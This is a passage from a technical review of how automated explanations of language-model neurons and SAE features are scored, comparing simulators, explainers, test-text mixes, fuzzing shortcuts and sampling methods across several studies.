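The explainer averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55, and the explainer scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. A paired t-test, which compares the two scores neuron by neuron, gave a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of neurons. An average lead of 0.06 with this p-value implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.09 across neurons, which would put the explainer ahead on about three neurons in four, as observed. Its advantage was therefore small but fairly consistent, and did not depend on a few neurons that the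 expert got badly wrong.

The final scores used fresh texts, so neither the explainer nor the expert could gain by fitting the validation texts. Both could still fit the simulator, and the explainer had several advantages in doing so. It had learned from explanations that scored well with this simulator, and its 25 candidates were then narrowed to the one with the best simulator score. The simulator had also learned its task from explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, so it may have been better at applying explanations in that model's style than in a person's. The expert could adapt to the simulator only over about three attempts per neuron.

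A difference in score may mean little to a reader, as with the reinforcement learning neuron. The explainer described technical terms related to reinforcement learning, quoted three examples, and scored 0.83. The expert also described terms related to reinforcement learning, listed seven examples, including "policy", "converge" and "training", and scored 0.74. Both identify the subject correctly. The explainer's examples may be closer to the tokens that activate the neuron, or their form may suit the simulator better, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

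Some evidence suggests that this training does not fully explain the result. The explainer still led, though by a smaller margin, when the simulator was a model without the special training. The expert and the explainer also tended to score well on the same neurons. Choi and colleagues consider this a good sign, though not proof that the simulator's scores match people's judgments of explanations.

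The comparison supports the claim that automated explanations can match a careful expert's on this score, with a tiny fraction of the labor. It is weaker evidence that the explainer understands neurons better than the expert, because the expert had fewer attempts and no training on the simulator's choices.

The fine-tuned explainer is unlikely to account for most of the rise from 0.15 in 2023 to 0.61, because scores for human explanations also rose. OpenAI's contractors scored low on GPT-2 XL in 2023, although their explanations were better than GPT-4's. In the Llama survey, an expert with three attempts per neuron scored 0.55, close to the fine-tuned explainer. The two groups of human explanations are not directly comparable either, because the expert had the simulator's feedback and was more skilled than the other candidates for the job.

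### Weaker activations and new sentences

Each score is based on 25 texts, 20 of which are among those that activate the neuron most. The validation set contains about a third of a million conversations plus web texts, so these 20 are fewer than one in 15,000 of its texts. An explanation can therefore score well even if it leaves out most of the neuron's moderate activity. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not represent a neuron's full behavior.

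The lab encountered this problem in its own tool, where some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on unrelated texts. Its early trials also showed that users who want to change a model's behavior need to know where a neuron stays inactive, particularly in contexts similar to those that activate it. A score based mainly on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly provides little information about either kind of context.

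Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested explanations from the database without the simulator. For each of 2,560 neurons, 80 from each layer, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the neuron according to its explanation and five that should not. An explanation passed if the neuron's peak activation was higher on average in the first group. The database explanations passed for 89.8% of the neurons. Explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same activation data, without the selection among many candidates, passed for 85.6%.

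The higher pass rate is evidence that the database explanations are better on a measure that wasn't used to select them. But the test is lenient, since a useless explanation would pass about half the time and a vague one can pass if it names roughly the right subject. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested how well explanations describe a neuron's effect on the model's output. On that test, the database explanations did worse than explanations based on the words the neuron makes more likely.

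## Same explanations, different simulators and test texts

A simulation score depends on the explanation, the simulator and the test texts, and the simulators and test texts changed between 2023 and 2024. Two studies replaced only the simulator and kept the explanations and neurons the same, so any change in score comes from the simulator.

### Replacing the simulator

Choi and colleagues scored the explanations for their 100 Llama neurons a second time with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. This model is almost nine times as large as their own simulator but was not trained for the task. They prompted it the same way Bills and colleagues had prompted GPT-4.

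| Simulator | Fine-tuned explainer | Human expert | Neurons on which the explainer led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The explainer's average fell by 0.23 and the expert's by 0.21, about 38% each. If the fine-tuned simulator had mainly given higher scores to the explainer's style of wording, the explainer's average should have fallen much more than the expert's. Instead, the fine-tuned simulator helped both almost equally.

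It is hard to say which simulator gives the fairer score. The prompted model may have applied good explanations badly, and Choi and colleagues did not look for a better prompt. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on other neurons of the same model, using texts chosen in the same way as the test texts, so it may have learned to predict some activity without the explanation.

Chen replaced the simulator for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, using GPT-4's explanations and test texts from the 2023 survey. One replacement was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the 2023 prompt. The others were Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, and two small open models of the same type, both called Laya.

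| Simulator | Average score of GPT-4's explanations |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, as published in 2023 | 0.160 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 0.125 |
| Laya, 322 million parameters | 0.012 |
| Laya, 421 million parameters | 0.000 |

The Laya models failed at the task, since they scored no better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones. The other three simulators' scores differ by only 0.07. Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons, but its lead disappears in rank correlation (0.074 for Jev, 0.083 for GPT-4), which compares only the order of the activations. Jev's training data are undisclosed and may include OpenAI's release. The gap between GPT-4 and the 8B model could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

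Jev can use the whole text, while GPT-4 can use only the part up to the current token, which may have given Jev an advantage. When Chen removed this difference on 100 neurons, Jev's average barely changed, from 0.185 to 0.182.

GPT-4's explanations therefore score low with every general-purpose simulator that Chen tried, so GPT-4's weakness as a simulator is unlikely to have been the main reason for the low scores of 2023. A simulator trained on GPT-2 XL's neurons might still raise the scores, as training did for Llama, but neither study built one.

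### How much of the rise comes from the simulator

The average rose by 0.46, from 0.15 to 0.61. On the Llama neurons, switching from a prompted to a fine-tuned simulator adds 0.23, half of the rise.

The simulator's share of the rise is smaller if the calculation starts from the GPT-2 XL explanations. Fine-tuning the simulator multiplied both Llama averages by about 1.6. If it did the same for GPT-2 XL, that average would go from 0.15 to 0.24, and the simulator would account for a fifth of the rise. The simulator's share on the Llama neurons is about two thirds if the rise is measured in explained variance, which is the square of the score. No single percentage is correct, because the benefit of a better simulator depends on how much of the neuron's behavior the explanation describes.

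The rest of the rise, from 0.15 to 0.38, reflects all the other differences between the surveys combined. The explainer and the subject model changed, and the texts came from chatbot conversations and web pages instead of GPT-2's training data.

The mix of test texts also changed, from five top and five random texts in 2023 to 20 top and five random texts in 2024. Suppose a neuron fires once in each top text and never in the random ones. Given an explanation that is slightly too broad, the simulator predicts every real firing, plus one false firing in each random text. With the 2023 mix, half of the predicted firings are real, and the score is about √0.5, or 0.71. With the 2024 mix, the same explanation and simulator score about √0.8, or 0.89, because 20 of the 25 predicted firings are real. If the false firings were in the top texts instead, one in each, the mix would make no difference.

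The Llama survey also scored each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A neuron that responds positively to one subject and negatively to another therefore counts as two simple units instead of one polysemantic neuron. This probably raised the scores, but neither study measured by how much.

The selection effect of about 0.04 in the Llama database plays no part here, because the 0.61 comes from separate test texts.

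| What changed | Average score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to fine-tuned simulator, Llama explanations | 0.38 to 0.61 | Measured on 100 neurons |
| GPT-4 to another general-purpose simulator, GPT-2 XL explanations | 0.160 to 0.125 or 0.197 | Measured on 400 neurons |
| Scoring on the texts used for selection | About 0.04 too high in the database, no effect on 0.61 | Measured on 100 neurons |
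| Explainer, subject model, text source, mix of test texts and split by sign | 0.15 to 0.38 | Confounded |

One result from the Llama project suggests that the explainer does not account for all of the confounded part. Choi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, write explanations using the 2023 prompt format, which lists one token and its activation per line. This format scored lower than their own but still higher than the 2023 survey's 0.151. They mention the subject model and the texts as possible reasons. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, so its explanations are unlikely to have been much better than GPT-4's. Llama's neurons may be easier to explain, or the test may be easier to pass.

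### A score from the order of the texts

In OpenAI's files, each neuron's five top texts come before its random ones. Chen wrote a rule that uses only this order and ignores the explanation and the content of the texts. It predicts 1 at every token of the first five texts and 0 at every token of the others. The rule scored 0.227 on average and beat GPT-4's simulations on 287 of the 400 neurons.

GPT-4 cannot have used this rule, because it did not see the order of the texts, and Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data. But an explanation can give a simulator similar information. For example, if the explanation is "days of the week", a text full of weekdays is probably a top text.

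Chen uses a formula to separate the benefit of recognizing top texts from success at finding the right tokens:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w + \eta\hat\eta\; r_b$$

Here η² is the share of the variance in the true activations due to differences between the texts' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. The within-text correlation *r_w* is the correlation between true and simulated activations after subtracting each text's average from its tokens. The between-text correlation *r_b* is the correlation between the true and simulated averages. Chen's rule predicts the same value throughout each text, so η̂ is 1 and the first term vanishes. Its score is therefore *r_b* times η, which cannot exceed η. On the 400 neurons, η averages 0.288.

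| | GPT-4 | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Within-text correlation *r_w* | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| Between-text correlation *r_b* | 0.270 | 0.322 |
| Spread between texts η̂ | 0.296 | 0.393 |
| Pooled score *r* | 0.160 | 0.197 |

Putting GPT-4's averages into the formula gives about 0.13 for the first term and 0.02 for the second. The sum is not exactly 0.160 because the formula holds for each neuron, not for the averages. Most of GPT-4's low score comes from finding the right tokens within texts. Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 comes mainly from telling the texts apart (0.027) rather than from choosing better tokens within them (0.010).

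Choi and colleagues did not split their scores this way, so the between-text part of the 0.61 is unknown. The mix of texts gives some indication. Suppose a neuron fires with equal strength on a share *f* of the tokens in top texts and never in random ones, all texts are equally long, and a share *q* of them are top texts. Then

$$\eta^2 = \frac{(1-q)\,f}{1-q f}$$

If *f* is 0.15, η is about 0.29 with the 2023 mix (*q* = 0.5) and about 0.19 with the 2024 mix (*q* = 0.8). A rule that only separates top texts from random ones would score lower on the Llama test, so such a rule probably doesn't explain Llama's higher scores.

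### Shuffled explanations

Shuffling the explanations among the GPT-2 XL neurons while keeping the same test texts lowered Jev's average score from 0.197 to 0.017. Almost all of Jev's score therefore depends on having the right explanation.

Chen repeated the control for 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small, using test texts that lacked some of the usual cues. Chen tested each feature on about ten 64-token passages of ordinary web text, half of them chosen at random. In the other half, the feature was active, and its strongest activation could be anywhere in the passage.

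| Simulator | Right explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages. A rule that always predicts activity at the same position scored at most 0.015. A stronger rule, which uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature, averaged 0.171, and the 8B model beat it on only 25 of the 49 features.

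The passages also had to begin with the marker that GPT-2 uses for the start of a text. Without the marker, the first real word gets an unusually large internal vector, and a median of 84% of the SAE's activation falls on that word. Chen's recomputed activations for texts on Neuronpedia correlated with the site's published values at 0.978 with the marker and 0.082 without it. If researchers leave out the marker, a correct explanation can fail because the activations are wrong.

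Choi and colleagues report no shuffled control for their fine-tuned simulator, although this control is more important for a fine-tuned simulator than for a prompted model. Chen's small scorer, which was trained on stored texts, kept 31% of its score with shuffled explanations, compared with 6% for Jev. On the new passages, Chen's scorer lost 63% of its score, about twice Jev's loss.

Some evidence suggests that the Llama simulator uses the explanation. For neuron 8,883, its scores for five explanations on the same texts ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. A simulator that ignored the explanation would have scored the same for all five. But this is only one neuron, and the average score with shuffled explanations could still be well above zero.

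### Shortcuts in fuzzing

Chen found larger problems in fuzzing, where a model judges whether marked tokens fit an explanation. Neuronpedia stores the results of such tests for many SAE features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 examples in which the feature is active and five in which it is not. The active examples are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is on the middle token in 91.3% of them.

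On 500 random features, the language models that served as judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.838. Two rules that ignore the explanation did better:

- Answering yes whenever the middle token has a mark scored 0.979.
- Counting the marks scored 0.969, because inactive examples have 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. The first rule depends on this reconstruction and would score 0.880 if the marks in inactive examples were placed at random. The second result is more reliable because the count does not depend on the marks' positions.

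The current version of EleutherAI's scoring code no longer centers its examples by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive examples. A rule based on that position scored 0.978. The code also reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test examples.

The judges do not seem to have relied on the middle token. Judging by that token gave the wrong answer on only 16 examples per judge. Of these, each judge accepted nine or ten of the 11 active examples and rejected all five inactive ones, close to what a careful reader of the explanation would do. It is harder to rule out that the judges relied on the number of marks, because they were somewhat more accurate on features where counting marks worked well.

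Chen also derived a limit for any rule that uses only the marks:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the marks in active and inactive examples differ. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never look alike. The remedy is to draw the marks in inactive examples from the same distribution as those in active ones, so that no rule based on the marks alone can do better than 0.5. Chen has not yet built such a test.

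### Whether the ranking changes

A shortcut that raised every score equally would make averages misleading but would not change the ranking of the units. Chen tested this with Jev on the 49 SAE features. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centered examples and 0.331 on the new passages, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the new passages. The two rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.732), so the test did not show that the shortcut reorders features.

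The test could have missed a moderate effect. In simulated data, Chen's criterion detected a reordering only when the position of the activation peak made up at least 60% of the score. The test also used only one simulator, and it examined SAE features rather than neurons.

Ranking several explanations of the same feature is harder. Chen had Jev score all 105 of Neuronpedia's explanations for the 49 features, two for most features. For 36 features, the same explanation scored highest on the centered examples and on the new passages. But the top explanation also differed between two halves of the same set of texts in 25% to 31% of cases, so about ten texts per feature are too few to choose reliably between explanations. Choi and colleagues used 25 texts to choose among 25 candidates, so some of their choices were probably arbitrary, especially between candidates with similar scores.

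### Drawing the test examples again

van der Ben and colleagues found much larger swings. For about 240 SAE features of Pythia-160M, they took ten random texts from each feature's 100 most activating ones, had a model write and score an explanation, and repeated this five times. They did the same for 159 features of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. The averages of the simulation scores were:

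| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

The range for Pythia is 0.65, larger than the 0.46 rise from 0.15 to 0.61. The explanations hardly changed between draws. For one Pythia feature, three draws produced the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but it scored 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. The ten highest-scoring features overlapped between draws no more than expected by chance.

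Random variation between features cannot explain these averages, because with around 240 features and the spread that van der Ben and colleagues report, it would move an average by only about 0.02. The two models also have almost the same pattern across the five draws, although they share no features. The cause is probably something common to each draw, such as which positions it selected from the list of 100 or the order in which the scoring model received the texts.

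The scoring prompt may have made this worse. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but the printed prompt calls for one number per text. If the scores came from that prompt, each correlation used only a few numbers, compared with 640 per neuron in the GPT-2 XL survey. The paper's appendix attributes 50% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores to the draw, while the main text gives 59%.

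Van der Ben and colleagues found that simulation scores were much more stable when they paraphrased the explanation and kept the texts fixed than when they drew new texts. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features. For Pythia, it was 0.86 across paraphrases and about zero across draws of texts. Fuzzing scores reached only 0.24 across paraphrases, so they depend heavily on how the explanation is worded.

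The Llama survey does not seem to have the same instability. Its check of 100 neurons on separate test texts produced scores that were close to the old ones and highly correlated with them.

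## Same neurons, different explainers

When researchers have changed only the explainer, with the same units and scoring, the gains have mostly been below 0.1. Several of these experiments used SAE features rather than neurons, so their gains are more informative here than their absolute scores. By comparison, changing the simulator raised the average score of one set of Llama explanations from 0.38 to 0.61.

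### Larger explainers

More capable explainers scored higher in the experiments of Bills and colleagues, but Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain 960 random GPT-2 XL neurons and GPT-4 explain 480, with a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator for both. With the 2023 prompt, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.096 on average and GPT-4's scored 0.121. With a plainer prompt, GPT-4's advantage disappeared, with averages of 0.125 for GPT-3.5 and 0.124 for GPT-4.

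*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares three models and a person as explainers of SAE features. These are the median scores:

| Explainer | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Human | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Increasing the explainer's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the simulation score by 0.03, and using Claude raised it by only 0.01 more. The researchers had not adapted their prompt to Claude, which may have lowered its score. The 8B row is also doubtful. The study's separate comparison of judges lists identical fuzzing and detection results for Llama 8B, down to the quartiles, so the weaker model may have both written and judged these explanations.

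The human explanations of 100 SAE features had the highest simulation scores, by 0.06. In the Llama survey, the automated explainer led the human expert by the same margin. The prompted models in the SAE comparison had neither that explainer's training nor its 25 attempts per neuron, which suggests that training and selection, rather than a better understanding of neurons, put the Llama explainer ahead. But the two comparisons also differed in the units explained and the people who explained them.

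### What the explainer reads

Lee and colleagues tried four simpler alternatives to the 2023 prompt, which lists tokens with their activations. Their Summary prompt shows the normal text followed by a list of the most active tokens, and Highlight puts brackets around those tokens instead. The other two prompts combine these methods, and one of them also includes activation values. Summary used an average of 959 tokens per neuron, less than half as many as the 2023 prompt.

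The researchers judged the explanations in three ways. First, they used simulation. Second, they measured how close each explanation came to a known answer, using an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Third, five of the researchers rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, Summary | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, Summary |
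|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random neurons | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| Simulation, neurons above 0.35 in 2023 | 0.242 | 0.293 | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| Similarity to the answer, neuron puzzles | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.856 | 0.866 |
| Human rating | 3.49 | 4.31 | 4.37 | 4.40 |

With GPT-3.5, Summary raised simulation scores by 0.03 to 0.05 and ratings by 0.8 points. On 3,880 neurons, it also brought GPT-3.5's explanations closer to those GPT-4 had written for OpenAI (0.880 against 0.847). With GPT-4, no difference in simulation or ratings was significant. The puzzle results favor Summary with both explainers, but there were only 19 puzzles and the evidence is borderline. The second row slightly favors the original prompt, because the researchers picked those neurons for their high scores with GPT-4 and that prompt.

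Average ratings don't show the large differences between prompts on single neurons. For a neuron in layer 5, GPT-4 wrote "the partial word 'amy', regardless of the context" with one prompt (rated 4.6) and "adjectives related to texture" with the Highlight prompt (rated 2.6). The Summary prompt was the best on average, but it produced the worst of the five explanations for a neuron in layer 42.

Choi and colleagues also found that highlighted tokens worked better than token-activation pairs when GPT-4o-mini was the explainer. Their fine-tuned simulator was biased toward the highlighted format, because its training explanations came from that format. But the highlighted format also did better on 100 neurons with a prompted simulator. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, so this result fits the pattern that layout matters most for weaker explainers.

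The choice of exemplars can matter as much as their layout. In the SAE study, explanations based only on top-activating texts had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for those based on texts from all levels of activation. One feature responds to "buffer" and related words. The explainer's description of it as the concept of a buffer, based on the top texts, scored 0.80, while an explanation based on the wider sample, which added zones, cushions and the television character Buffy, scored 0.95.

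The wider sample can also hide a pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57, while the top texts led to a correct one that scored 0.89. The wider sample's average advantage depends on the test, which drew equally from all levels of activation. On the 2023 test, which emphasized top texts, including weaker excerpts in the sample had lowered the scores.

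More examples helped up to a point. The median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 with 10 examples to 0.76 with 40, and was 0.75 with 60.

### Reasoning before answering

Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's explanations scored lower with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They suspect that this prompting made the candidate explanations more alike. However, their chain-of-thought prompt used two worked examples, and they found separately that one example worked better than several, so the extra example may explain part of the drop.

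Extra examples lowered the score even when the explainer wrote only one candidate. Variety makes no difference in that case, so less variety cannot be the whole reason for the drop. The examples may have steered GPT-4o-mini towards the subjects or wording they contained.

When EleutherAI had Llama 3 70B reason before writing its explanations, the model focused on irrelevant details and the explanations became vague. Adding activation values or lists of the tokens that a feature promotes did not significantly improve the scores either. In the later SAE study, reasoning left the median fuzzing score at 0.76 and lowered detection from 0.74 to 0.73. None of these experiments used a model trained to reason at length, so they do not rule out a benefit with newer explainers.

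### Many attempts

Choi and colleagues call best-of-k sampling their most effective way to improve explanations. They plotted the average score of the best explanation against the number of candidates for 2,000 random neurons. The scores followed a power law with a ceiling, which has the form

$$S(k) = S_\infty - C\,k^{-\alpha}$$

Here *S(k)* is the average score with *k* candidates, *S*<sub>∞</sub> is the ceiling, and *C* and α are positive constants. Each doubling of *k* shrinks the distance to the ceiling by the same factor, so the first few extra candidates help most. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50.

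The gain depends on how much the candidates' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 25 is 1.97 above, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above.

The selected score overstates the improvement, however. Suppose each measured score is the sum of the explanation's true quality and an unrelated error, both with bell-shaped distributions and with standard deviations σ<sub>q</sub> and σ<sub>e</sub>. The highest score then tends to belong to a candidate that is both good and lucky, and

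$$\text{true gain} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} \times \text{measured gain}$$

If σ<sub>q</sub> is 0.08 and σ<sub>e</sub> is 0.06, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 25 will score about 0.20 above the average candidate, but its true quality will be only 0.13 higher.

The error comes partly from the validation texts and partly from the simulator. New texts remove the first part, but the second remains if the same simulator does the scoring. A list of word fragments might outscore an equally accurate general description on every set of texts, only because lists are easier for the simulator to apply.

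A better explainer needs fewer samples to reach the same score. After Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 candidate explanations for each neuron, 50 samples from the new model scored as well as 150 from the original. The fitted curve also levelled off at a higher score. If the same ratio held for the database, the original model would have needed about 75 candidates to match the 25 behind each explanation, and scoring them would have taken about 8,700 GPU hours instead of 2,891.

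A second round of this distillation, with Llama 3.1 8B as the student, brought a much smaller gain. Both rounds trained the explainer to write the kind of explanations the simulator had scored highly, so any bias in the simulator could carry over into the explanations even when only one is sampled.

Some of the improvement must be real, because the database explanations also beat those of the untuned GPT-4o-mini in the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which used newly written sentences and no simulator.

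### Revision after feedback

Instead of generating independent candidates, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its own explanation. GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 changed the explanation to fit the results. For the explanation "the word stop", a useful counterexample would be a sentence with "stop" but no "don't". The revisions raised the scores. Testing counterexamples also addresses a weakness of exemplars, which mostly show where a neuron is active.

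In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of a different kind of revision on MLP neurons. Their system breaks a broad explanation into single conditions and groups these by meaning. This gave about five groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and two to three in the other two models. The system then improves one explanation per group. In each round, the explainer receives all earlier versions with their scores and writes a new one.

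| Subject model | Scores before revision | Scores after revision | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.10 |

The ranges cover four layers in each model, and revision helped in all twelve layers. The scores are not comparable with those of the Llama survey because each explanation here has to cover only one part of a neuron's behavior. In a closer look at 20 Llama neurons, scores leveled off after about five rounds of revision.

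Each unrevised explanation was a single attempt, so the comparison does not show that feedback works better than sampling several candidates. If the scores of independent candidates for a group had a standard deviation of 0.06, the best of six would beat a single attempt by about 0.08 on average, without any feedback. A fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts and score the best explanation from each on new texts with a different simulator.

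*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* also reports that revising explanations repeatedly, here along a tree of alternatives, improves them. Its tests use sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, because these are more likely than random text to reveal that an explanation is too broad.

### Explainers that run experiments

An agent can go further and choose its own tests. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, built one with Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. It could write sentences to test a hypothesis, look at weaker activations, and strengthen a feature to see how Gemma's output changed. They compared it with Delphi, EleutherAI's software, which writes an explanation in one step from a set of examples. Human interpretability researchers explained the same 27 features with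 similar tools.

| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including an embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one step | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The agent produced no measured gain and cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. It sometimes found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. On one feature, it tried 45 rewordings, gained about 2%, and ran no further experiments. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

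The low human scores are harder to interpret. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better, because they include the weaker activations and exceptions that a careful investigation finds. The judge, another language model, had trouble applying the extra qualifications.

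If they are right, an agent that investigates more thoroughly could lose points for it. But their view rests partly on criteria they set themselves, and a qualification a judge cannot apply may also confuse a human reader. The agent gave clearly better explanations for some features where Delphi had failed. One of these features responds to words about television, but Delphi had described it as responding to the preposition "on".

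### Explainers that read the vector

The explainers described so far all work from texts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain an SAE feature from its vector alone. They insert the vector into the explainer's input as if it were a word, ask what it means, and fine-tune the explainer to answer with the feature's existing Neuronpedia label. If the feature comes from a different model than the explainer, a learned projection matrix can convert the vector into the explainer's format.

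The test used 1,550 features from Llama 3.1 8B that the explainers had not seen in training. A simulator trained the same way as the one for the Llama survey scored the explanations. GPT-4.1-mini also rated how close they were to the Neuronpedia labels, from 0 to 1.

| Source of the explanation | Simulation score | Similarity to label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.451 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 0.446 | 0.770 |
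| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained | 0.427 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, projection aligned beforehand | 0.452 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, projection started at random | 0.395 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 0.406 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 0.364 | 0.401 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.337 | 0.585 |
| Neuronpedia label | 0.433 | 1 |

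Training raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.09 over the untrained version. The trained model also scored 0.02 higher than the labels it had learned from. It could do so because many of those labels are wrong, and a model trained on thousands of them may learn the general pattern without copying each error. For a feature active on phrases like "rather than", the Neuronpedia label mentioned computational terms, while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

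Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. The gap of 0.045 between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen supports this. Llama also needed less data. With 1,024 training features per layer, about 0.8% of the total, it reached 80% of its final simulation score, while Qwen reached 24% of its own.

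But the results for related models suggest that a model explains features better when their vectors are in a format close to its own, even if they come from another model. Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B, although it was explaining another model. The two models' internal vectors are almost the same, so Llama 3 8B can read the features in nearly its own format. The 70B model caught up on simulation when its projection started from an alignment of its vectors with those of the model it was explaining. Qwen's projection never started from such an alignment.

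For a second subject model, Gemma 2 9B, the model's own explanations had a similarity of 0.43 to the labels, compared with 0.57 for its Instruct version's and 0.34 for Llama's. The Instruct version may have done better than the model itself because it was better at following instructions.

These gains may not carry over to neurons. The method worked for directions in the residual stream, but in early experiments explainers performed poorly on features from other parts of the model.

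### Which gains are largest

Sampling many candidate explanations probably ranks first, since Choi and colleagues found it more effective than anything else they tried. The other changes can be ranked by their effect on simulation scores, although the units and simulators differ between rows.

| Change | Gain | Does it flatten? |
|---|---|---|
| Revision with scores as feedback | 0.05 to 0.10 | Yes, after about five rounds |
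| Training an explainer to read its own vectors | 0.09 over the untrained model | Mostly, since 0.8% of the features gave 80% of the final score |
| Plainer prompt for GPT-3.5 | 0.03 to 0.05 | Yes, no gain with GPT-4 |
| Llama 8B to 70B as explainer | 0.03 | Yes, Claude added 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the 2023 prompt | 0.025 | Yes, no gain with the Summary prompt |
| Chain-of-thought | None, or a small loss | No gain to flatten |

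The gains from a better prompt, a better model, revision and sampling cannot simply be added together. A better prompt and a better model have partly overlapping effects. Revision and sampling both work by producing more explanations to choose from using the simulator's scores, and both help less when the explainer is stronger.

The units themselves may limit how accurately they can be explained. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped their features by how much of the activation fell on a single token. The best explanations, whether they came from a person, an agent or a single prompt, averaged 91.6% for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five most scattered.

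## Same explainer, different units

Replacing neurons with other units has changed scores much more than replacing the explainer, which has mostly added less than 0.1. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues raised the average score from 0.147 to 0.718 by explaining directions instead of neurons. Later studies found gaps of up to about 0.45 between neurons and SAE features. Some of these gaps depend on how the researchers chose the units and what they counted as a neuron.

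### Directions tuned to their explanations

A direction is a list of weights *θ*, one for each neuron in a layer. If *x<sub>t</sub>* lists the activations of all 6,400 neurons in a GPT-2 XL layer at token *t*, the direction's activation is

$$a_t = \theta \cdot x_t$$

A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Bills and colleagues searched for directions that score well. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search starts from a random direction and alternates between two steps:

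1. GPT-4 explains the current direction and uses the explanation to simulate its activations, *s<sub>t</sub>*.
2. The search holds *s<sub>t</sub>* constant and adjusts *θ* to raise the correlation between *θ · x<sub>t</sub>* and *s<sub>t</sub>*.

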